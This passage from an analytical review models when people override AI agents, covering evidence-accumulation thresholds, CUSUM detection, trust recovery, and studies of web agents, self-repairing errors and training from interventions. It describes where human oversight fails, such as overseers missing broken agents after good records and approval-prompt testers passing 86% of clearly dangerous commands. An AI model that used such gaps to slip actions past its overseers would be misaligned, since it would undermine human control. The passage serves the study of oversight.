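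The traffic research is just as divided. Of the publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, five compared falling thresholds with fixed ones. Two supported falling thresholds, two found that fixed ones did at least as well, and the result of the fifth depended on how the researchers measured fit. In 2023, one group used a falling threshold to model drivers' decisions to overtake, but a year later it found that a fixed one fitted the same data about as well. Two publications estimated the threshold separately for different traffic situations and found that people needed the least evidence when the approaching vehicle was at an intermediate distance, a pattern that a threshold that only falls cannot produce.

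Even a better fit would not prove that the threshold falls, because a changing drift can have a similar effect, as Bontje and colleagues point out. Sheng and colleagues built a falling threshold into their model of drivers who hear a takeover warning. With the fitted values, the threshold drops by half in about three seconds, while the difference between experienced and novice drivers is only about 7% of the initial threshold. Because the model assumes a falling threshold, these values only estimate how fast it would have to fall if that assumption is correct.

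All of these decisions last seconds. They show that impatience can matter within a single choice, but not whether an overseer's threshold changes over an afternoon.

### Impatience that looks like accumulated distrust

Urgency could explain why the programmer stopped the agent at the seventh slip even if distrust did not accumulate. Suppose a slip worth 1 point occurs every minute. The programmer judges each slip by itself, but multiplies its points by the number of minutes they have been watching and stops the agent when the result reaches 7. The first slip counts as 1 and the seventh as 7. The programmer needs to keep track only of the time, not the number of slips.

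A momentary trigger combined with growing impatience therefore predicts a rising hazard over a run of equal errors, just as accumulation does. Researchers can separate the two by varying the number of errors while keeping the time the same. In the experiment where the stop button becomes active after 40 minutes, the final error comes at the same time in every group that sees errors. Impatience would make all the groups more likely to stop the agent, including the one that had seen no errors, whereas accumulated distrust would affect only the groups that had seen some.

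A falling threshold can also be impossible to distinguish from a higher drift. Suppose the programmer in the 20-minute example has a threshold that starts at 10 and falls by 0.25 points a minute. They act when

D(t) = 10 − 0.25t

which is the same moment at which D(t) + 0.25t reaches 10. Since D has a drift of 0.5, the sum has a drift of 0.75. The override times are exactly those of a programmer with a fixed threshold of 10 and a drift of 0.75, with a mean of about 13 minutes and a standard deviation of about 5. No number of override times from this one situation could tell the two programmers apart.

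Changing the agent's behaviour could distinguish a falling threshold from a fixed one. If a worse agent doubled the drift that comes from its actions, the programmer with the falling threshold would have a total drift of 1.25 and override after 8 minutes on average. The programmer with the fixed threshold would have a drift of 1.5 and override after 6.7 minutes.

### Separating the threshold from the drift

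Even if thresholds stay fixed within a session, they may differ between sessions or between people. Override rates are a poor way to find out. Starting from a threshold of 10 and a drift of 0.5, a researcher could get a mean override time of 40 minutes either by doubling the threshold or by halving the drift:

| | Threshold doubled (a = 20, v = 0.5) | Drift halved (a = 10, v = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
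| Mean time to override | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Standard deviation | 13 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Overrides by minute 20 | 2% | 19% |
| Overrides by minute 40 | 56% | 62% |
| Overrides by minute 80 | 99% | 93% |

A researcher who only counted overrides in 40-minute sessions would need more than 1,000 people in each condition to reliably detect the difference between 56% and 62%. The times themselves are far more informative. If m is their mean and s their standard deviation, rearranging the formulas for the mean and variance gives:

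v = σ√m / s

a = m × v

With σ = 1 and a mean override time of 40 minutes, a standard deviation of 12.6 minutes implies a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 20, while a standard deviation of 25.3 minutes implies a drift of 0.25 and a threshold of 10. About 20 override times in each condition would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

This works only if the times come from one person or from very similar people. Suppose everyone has a drift of 0.5, and their thresholds average 20 with a standard deviation of 11. The pooled times would have a mean of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 25, the same as if everyone had a threshold of 10 and a drift of 0.25. The researcher would conclude that these overseers see weak evidence, when actually their thresholds are high on average and vary widely.

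### Limits on what the parameters can reveal

Evidence has no natural unit, so doubling the drift, the threshold and the noise together leaves the timing of every override unchanged. Researchers therefore usually fix the noise, σ, at 1, and any change in the true noise then appears as a change in the estimated drift and threshold. Suppose an agent becomes less erratic, so that the true noise in the programmer's distrust falls from 1 to 0.5 while the threshold stays at 10 and the drift at 0.5. A model that still assumes σ = 1 would report a threshold of 20 and a drift of 1, and the programmer would seem twice as cautious even though their threshold had stayed the same.

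A model with one threshold also cannot distinguish a higher starting point from a lower threshold. A programmer who reads a bad review of an agent before using it might begin with 4 points of distrust and a threshold of 10, or with no distrust and a threshold of 6. In both cases, 6 more points lead to an override. The review might instead make each error count for more, which would raise the drift. Asking the programmer to rate their trust before the session could help separate a change in initial distrust from a change in the threshold.

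In the driver data, Zhong and colleagues found that drift and threshold rose together in their fitted models, which they interpreted to mean that drivers who accumulate distrust faster also need more of it to take over. A simpler explanation is that a single takeover time mostly determines the ratio of the two. In the earlier example, a driver with d = 1 and a threshold of 50 takes over after 50 seconds on average if the difference in driving is 0.1. A driver with d = 2 and a threshold of 100 does the same. Their times differ only in spread, by about one second, and one takeover per drive isn't enough to measure that spread.

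Wrong assumptions elsewhere in a model can also make it look as if people adjust their thresholds, according to *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*. The fall in blocked commands during Anthropic's test sessions and the rise in interruptions among experienced users could each reflect a change in threshold, but neither figure is enough to establish one.

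### Four styles of supervising a web agent

The web-agent study by Huq, Wang and colleagues shows how differently people can supervise the same agent. Its dataset, CowCorpus, contains all 400 tasks that the 20 participants recorded. The agent ran in the user's own browser and highlighted each action it proposed. The user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The researchers report 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people, although their averages per task imply only about 500 human steps. Participants could attempt each task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so some of the most frustrating sessions may be missing.

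Participants described three main reasons for stepping in:

- The agent had made a mistake, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or was stuck repeating an action that did not work.
- It was going against their preferences, either because it had ignored a requirement like a price limit or because they had never stated the preference.
- The web page was too difficult for it, for example because of drop-down menus or tests designed to keep out bots.

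Some people also took over before anything had gone wrong, especially in tasks they were repeating because of earlier errors. This suggests that earlier errors influence overrides. They may have left these people with some distrust at the start of the new attempt, lowered their threshold, or taught them where the agent would fail.

Differences in a single override threshold do not fully explain the four styles (takeover, hands-on, hands-off and collaborative). A very high threshold would fit the hands-off group, who hardly ever intervened, and a slightly lower one would fit the takeover group, who intervened rarely and late. But an override threshold does not determine what people do after they take control. The takeover group tended to keep control and the collaborative group consistently gave it back, so a model would need at least a second threshold for returning control, as Gao and Lee's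 model of plant operators has. A low threshold alone also does not easily explain the hands-on group, who intervened often but relatively late in the task.

People therefore probably differ at least partly in the rules they follow. Some people may treat an intervention as a brief correction, and others as the point at which they stop using the agent for that task. The hands-off group may have had high thresholds or may not have been watching closely.

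The researchers could test this further with the ten standard tasks, which everyone did. If people differ only in their thresholds, a mistake that makes a patient person step in should almost always make an impatient person step in too, provided both have seen the same earlier steps. If they follow different rules, some mistakes would make the patient person step in but not the impatient one.

### Predicting the next intervention

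Huq, Wang and colleagues also trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. The models' input was the task history, the current web page and the agent's proposed action. The study reports that training raised one model's accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3% and another's from 18.3% to 81.7%, gains of 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points.

The gain is less impressive than it sounds because people intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would also have been right 85.3% of the time. Before training, the better model predicted an intervention at nearly every step, so it mostly learned to predict fewer. After training, it predicted 16 interventions, of which 8 were correct, and missed the other 29. It did learn something about timing, since half of its predicted interventions were correct, compared with about 15%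 if it had chosen steps at random.

The researchers then built the predictor into an agent that asked for help only when it predicted the user would step in. Users rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than the original across six questions about matters such as effort, control and speed. However, only 16 people rated the new agent, and 12 of them had never used the old one. The study also did not include an agent that asked equally rarely but at random moments, so users may have rated the new agent higher only because it asked less often.

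These predictions would be relevant to accumulation if they depended on a running total, but there is little sign that they do. In one test, the researchers removed the record of the user's earlier actions from a language model's input, and its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.3%. Those percentages fit a test of 59 steps, in which the difference would be only three steps. The record also shows what kind of supervisor the person is, so it would help predict their behaviour even if they judged each action separately.

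A better test would give the predictor the current step and the person's usual rate of intervention, then add the number of errors since the last intervention. If people accumulate distrust, the error count should improve the predictions. CowCorpus tasks may be too short to show this, since the agent typically took only six or seven steps.

The researchers also trained a separate model for each style except hands-off. Two of the three predicted their own group best, but the hands-on model predicted the takeover group better than the takeover model did. The researchers attribute this to a lack of data, as the takeover group's recordings contained only 11 steps with an intervention. It could also happen if the two groups react to similar mistakes and differ mainly in how much they tolerate. A single model with a different threshold for each group would be a fairer test of whether the styles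 differ only in threshold.

### When people and language models step in

People also differ from language models in when they intervene. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to monitor a simulated student, played by a small language model, as it reasoned through brain teasers. Half saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in at any point with a message. The other half read all of it before choosing whether and where they would have stepped in. Larger language models did the same task.

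| | Intervened | Average point in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People, reading as it appeared | 74% | 74% of the way through |
| People, after reading everything | 79% | 63% |
| Language models, reading as it appeared | 94% | 24% |
| Language models, after reading everything | 71% | 57% |

When reading along, people intervened less often and much later than the language models. Having the full reasoning changed people's behaviour little but made the models wait longer and intervene less. On puzzles that the student would have solved alone, the models' intervention rate fell from 72% to zero, while people's stayed at about 40%. With the full reasoning, the models also had information on whether the student's answer was correct, which explains much of their change.

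People intervened later on average than the language models, which could reflect a higher threshold but could also have other causes. The language models may have recognised wrong turns sooner because they knew more of the answers, which would give them a higher drift. People also had to write a message to intervene, which took more effort than reading on. They could still give feedback after reaching the end of the reasoning, which may have made their average later.

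The small difference in timing is better evidence on whether distrust accumulates. People who had read everything could pick the best moment in hindsight, and the point they picked was only 11 percentage points earlier than where people reading along stepped in. If distrust had built up slowly over many small signs, people reading along should have stepped in well after the moment that seemed best in hindsight. The short delay fits better with people reacting to a particular mistake soon after it appeared. But the two groups contained different people, and a message did not always show distrust. Many messages were hints or corrections, and someone can give a student a hint without distrusting them. Four of the 12 messages that people sent after reading a successful solution in full only praised or confirmed it.

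## Whether the evidence about an agent stays steady

Wald's sequential test assumes that every observation comes from the same unchanging source. AI agents often violate this assumption:

- Developers update the model behind an agent, so last month's record may be a poor guide to today's behaviour.
- Users give the agent new work. If it gets 2% of routine actions and 20% of difficult ones wrong, a shift from 10% to 50% difficult work raises its error rate from 3.8% to 11%, although the agent is the same.
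- Errors come in clusters. An agent that misreads a web page may click the wrong button five times, which looks like five errors but is really one.
- Some agents learn from overrides, so stepping in changes what the overseer will see later.

### How a good record can hide a change

Suppose each good action lowers distrust by 0.1, each bad one raises it by 2, and the overseer steps in when distrust reaches 6. Wald's test would use about these step sizes to tell an agent that gets 1.5% of its actions wrong from one that gets 11% wrong. Starting from zero, 200 good actions bring distrust down to −20 if it has no lower limit. If an update then breaks the agent, distrust has to rise by 26, which takes 13 bad actions in a row. If distrust cannot fall below zero, the overseer steps in after 3.

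A broken agent rarely fails every time. If its error rate rises from 1.5% to 11%, the unlimited sum takes an average of about 210 actions to reach the threshold, compared with about 45 for the sum with a floor.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the sum with a floor in 1954, for noticing when an industrial process had gone wrong. It is now known as the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM:

S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + x(n))

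Here x(n) is the step from Wald's test, and it is positive when the latest observation points to a change. An inspector raises the alarm when S reaches a limit. The floor makes sense because a process that worked perfectly an hour ago may have broken since.

The floor causes more false alarms. If the agent stays good, the sum without a floor has only about a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 6. With a floor, the sum will eventually reach 6, after roughly 11,000 actions on average, or about 18 hours at ten actions a minute.

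### Expecting the source to change

Page's test restarts from zero however good the record was. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out how much of the record a person should keep if the source can switch between two states, with the same probability H at every step:

L(n) = ψ(n) + LLR(n)

ψ(n) = L(n − 1) + ln[(1 − H)/H + exp(−L(n − 1))] − ln[(1 − H)/H + exp(L(n − 1))]

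For an overseer, L is the logarithm of the odds that the agent is currently unfit, and LLR is the weight of evidence from the latest action. ψ is the previous belief, weakened to allow for a switch since then. While the belief is weak, ψ is about (1 − 2H) times the previous L, which is an ordinary leak. As the belief gets stronger, ψ levels off at ±ln[(1 − H)/H]. Unlike reaching an override threshold, reaching this limit doesn't end the process, so new evidence can still reverse the belief.

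The table applies this rule to the same agent, with the same step sizes and threshold.

| Rule | Distrust after 200 good actions | Bad actions in a row to reach 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited sum (H = 0) | −20 | 13 |
| Switch expected once in 1,000 actions | −4.7 | 6 |
| Switch expected once in 100 actions | −2.4 | 5 |
| Switch expected once in 10 actions | −0.5 | Never reaches 6 |
| Page's test | 0 | 3 |

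An overseer who expects a switch every ten actions cannot reach a threshold of 6 because their distrust never rises above about 4.2, so they would need a lower one. The table also shows a reason for the leak in many accumulation models. Discounting old evidence is sensible when the source may have changed, even though it can look like a failure of memory.

Glaze and colleagues tested whether people do this. In one task, 48 people saw a star on each trial and judged which of two triangles it had come from. The source switched with a probability between 5% and 95% per trial, depending on the block, and nobody told participants the rate. They only partly adapted to it. When the true rate differed by 10 percentage points between blocks, the rate implied by a typical person's choices differed by about 4. In another task, 13 people watched moving dots that reversed direction. They behaved as if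 reversals came 0.37 times a second when the true rate was 0.1, and 1.1 times a second when it was 2.

The full rule described the choices of 34 of the 48 people better than a simple leak did. It also described the choices of 34 people better than a perfect sum with a limit did, though by a small margin. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* reports similar results from a larger group in a task with a changing source. No participant matched the ideal rule, but 77% were more accurate than a perfect sum of all the evidence would have been, and 88% were more accurate than someone using only the latest sample.

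An agent takes thousands of actions between updates, so its true switch rate per action is very low. If overseers overestimate low rates, as these participants did, they will discard a good record too quickly and override a stable agent too readily. But the participants knew there were two sources and had to keep judging which one was active, whereas a programmer may not wonder whether the agent has changed until something goes wrong.

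### Trust when reliability rises or falls

People who use an automated aid have to learn how reliable it is and notice when its reliability changes. One simple rule is to move the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. A larger fraction makes the estimate respond faster to change but also makes it more erratic. A learner can instead keep two estimates, one slow and one fast, and rely on the slow one until the fast one moves far enough away from it. This two-speed rule describes people's ratings of an aid's reliability fairly well, although individuals differ a great deal.

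Suppose both estimates start at 100%. After each outcome, the slow one moves 5% of the way toward it and the fast one 30%, and the learner switches to the fast estimate when the two differ by more than 30 points. After one failure the estimates are 95% and 70%, so the learner's belief is 95%. After a second they are 90% and 49%, so the belief drops to 49%. The second failure had this effect only because of the first, though an observer might think the second alone triggered the drop.

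In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) changed an aid's reliability over 300 trials in which people identified the dominant colour in a display. When reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and declined. Trust also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. It increased only in a group whose aid improved from 70% to 100%. The researchers conclude that trust is difficult to recover once people have used an unreliable system, and recommend that people start using automation only when it is reliable enough.

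A running sum could produce the same pattern without any special effect of a bad start. If reliability rose evenly, the aid that began at 50% made about 75 errors and the one that began at 70% made about 45. If each correct recommendation adds 1 point of trust and each error removes 4, trust would end 75 points below its starting level with the aid that began at 50% and 75 points above it with the other. Under this sum, the groups whose aid went from 50% to 100% and from 100% to 50% would also end with equal trust, because they saw the same number of errors in a different order. A fast leak fits less well, because anyone whose aid had become nearly perfect should then have had high trust by the end. People may also have stopped paying attention to an aid that was wrong half the time, and so missed its improvement.

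### A week without the system

Many people use an automated system only now and then, so their distrust may change while they are away from it. In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues had 25 people supervise a simulated partly automated car in two sessions a week apart. Each session had a tutorial and four drives of about seven minutes, and some of the car's stops were abrupt. Trust rose during the first session for 17 people, and 12 of them returned a week later with less trust than they had left with. Trust fell for seven people, and six of them returned with more than they had left with. The change during the session correlated with the change over the week at −0.57, which Hunter and colleagues interpret as partial forgetting.

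Random error in the ratings could explain much of this. The rating at the end of the first session is used to calculate both changes, added in the first and subtracted in the second. If nobody's trust had changed and every rating contained the same amount of random error, the expected correlation would be −0.5. A person who happened to give a high rating that day would seem to have gained trust and then forgotten it. Collecting several ratings at each point would have reduced this problem.

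If the forgetting is real, it is much slower than the leaks in models of a single drive. At the rate in Jeevanandam and Jain's model, nothing from the first session would have remained after the week. Hunter and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hartwich and colleagues in which trust did not change significantly over an eight-week gap. The simulated car in that experiment had made no errors.

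### What people cannot see after an override

Distrust can outlast the fault that caused it, because an overseer who has switched off a good agent may see nothing more of what it does. By contrast, an overseer who trusts a bad agent too much will see its errors and can learn from them.

Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe while it is off from automation they can observe only in use. For example, air-traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they do not accept its information, but someone who sorts pages by hand cannot tell whether the photocopier's automatic sorter has improved. In their simulation of a fault that is later repaired, simulated operators used both kinds equally until the repair, then returned sooner to the kind they could observe while it was off. Gao and Lee suggest this difference may explain why trust recovered quickly after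 a repair in some experiments and not in others.

Their equations imply that the delay can be very long. In the earlier plant operator calculation, manual control has an assumed capability of 0.7, and a fault reduces the automation's capability from 1.0 to 0.3. After the repair, an operator who can see the automation switches it back on within 5 steps. If the operator cannot see it, their belief only drifts back towards its initial value, by 2% of the remaining distance per step in the fitted model. Without noise, an operator who initially believed the automation's capability was 1.0 would take more than 150 steps to switch back. One who initially put it at 0.95 would never switch back, because their preference for the automation would settle at 0.25, just short of the 0.27 needed.

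Some overrides of an AI agent cut off more evidence about it than others. A programmer who rejects one command still sees the agent's next proposal, but one who cancels a subscription doesn't see how later versions behave. Developers could reduce this loss by letting a distrusted agent keep proposing actions without carrying them out. Researchers lose evidence too, because after an override they usually can't find out whether the agent would have corrected the error itself.

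### Errors that agents repair themselves

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recorded agent sessions in which nobody stepped in. 986 sessions involved computer tasks such as editing documents and spreadsheets, and 273 involved web tasks. Two language models marked when each error began, when the agent visibly recognised it and when it was resolved. Three researchers then checked every label.

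| | Computer tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Repaired by the agent | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps from error to repair | 2 | 3 |
| Longest time to repair | 78 steps | 48 steps |

In one web session, the agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field of a flight search and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem two steps after the wrong click and reopened the airline's site three steps later. The agent usually recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time it took to repair the error varied more.

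On the computer tasks, an error had a 55% chance of being repaired by the agent itself, so an overseer who stopped the agent as soon as an error began would often do so needlessly. Half of the repairs came within two steps, so an error that is still there after two steps has at most a 38% chance of being repaired later. On the web tasks, the chance falls from 33% to at most 20% after three steps. An overseer who steps in only when an error persists therefore avoids many needless overrides, and needs to remember only the last few steps.

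Waiting is still a bad rule when a single error can do lasting damage. Repairing only some errors was usually not enough to complete a task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired only some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none.

After an agent had repaired one type of error, it repaired later errors of that type 76% of the time, compared with 48% for later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues take this to mean that agents benefit from earlier repairs. It may also mean that some types of error are easy to repair every time.

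How long a user should wait before overriding an agent depends on the model. On tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% of its errors and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%. A user who had learned from the older model how long to wait would have intervened too early with the newer one. Both models are old as of late 2026, and current agents may well repair more.

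Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether the agent would repair an error, based on the task and up to five steps ending at the error. Depending on the model, the program missed 25% to 41% of the errors the agent left unrepaired. They did not test whether overrides based on these predictions would improve results.

### Agents that learn from overrides

The evidence also changes when developers use overrides to train the agent. The simplest method trains the agent to copy each correction, which works poorly if the person is not very good at the task. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the person's decision to step in. It gives the agent a reward of −1 for the action just before an override and 0 for everything else, then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that avoids overrides.

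Under this method, the person needs to step in at the right moments but does not need to act well. The simulated overseer usually steps in when their own action would be better than the agent's by more than a set margin, so the trigger depends on the current moment, with some noise. An agent learning to rotate a pen with a robotic hand averaged 78 with this timing and 35 with overrides at random moments, on a scale where the reference expert scores 100. Performance also fell when the simulated overseer judged actions less accurately.

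Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to override more explicitly. A person compares the value of what they would do with the value of what they expect the robot to do:

P(override) = Φ(Q(human's action) − Q(expected robot action) − c)

Q is the value of an action, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose the human's action is worth 5 and c is 1. The person steps in 84% of the time if they expect the robot's action to be worth 3, but 31% of the time if they expect it to be worth 4.5. So if an update makes the robot worse, a person who still expects 4.5 will let many bad actions pass.

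In a study with ten people and a robot arm, this model predicted overrides better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it uses only the current situation and assumes that people can accurately predict what the robot will do. They also note that people may wait for a recoverable failure before they take control.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that when people take over depends on more than the robot's current action. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs. The robot's latest action was about as close to the best available one when people took over as when they didn't. The difference was that the robot's progress had stalled or reversed in the steps before a takeover.

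This is evidence that people don't respond only to the latest action, but it is weaker evidence that their distrust accumulates. They may react to the robot being stuck now, without holding earlier failures against it. They could also react slowly and take over several steps after the action that prompted them. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated overseer that steps in when recent progress is too small. Six training methods ranked in the same order with this overseer as in tests with real people, though the researchers had tuned the overseer on human data and only four people took part in the tests.

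If overrides come late, training can penalize the wrong action. Suppose the programmer stops the agent at the seventh slip because of all seven. Under the method of Luo and colleagues, the seventh slip gets a reward of −1 and the other six get 0, the same as good actions. Reinforcement learning passes some of the penalty back to earlier steps, but these include the good actions between the slips, so the agent needs many more overrides to tell the two apart. The method can still work when overrides are late. With a human operator, a real robot learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate in about 20 minutes. In tests by Teegavarapu and colleagues, however, the method failed to learn two simulated tasks in the time available.

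*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) directly measured how delayed overrides affect an agent's learning. A driver who brakes just before the car hits a tree, for example, teaches it to avoid trees but not to stay on the road. The paper's simulated overseer adds up the agent's errors over a recent window and steps in when the sum exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises as the agent improves, on the assumption that people come to trust it to recover from small mistakes. With equal amounts of training data, a simulated humanoid scored 4,165 when overrides came early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 when they came late.

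Zhu and colleagues also trained agents on people's overrides in a simple highway simulation. One existing method treats the moments just before an override as bad and those well before it as good. Agents trained this way crashed or left the road in every test. The researchers then asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how late each override had been. An agent trained with these ratings failed in 34% of tests. The improvement was much smaller at a roundabout and an intersection.

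Missing overrides are a harder problem than late ones because nobody is there to rate the delay. Korkmaz and Bıyık treat a person not stepping in as a sign that the robot's action was good enough, which is reasonable only if the person was watching. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers let through 86% of the clearly dangerous commands. An agent trained on their responses in this way would have learned that most of those commands were acceptable.
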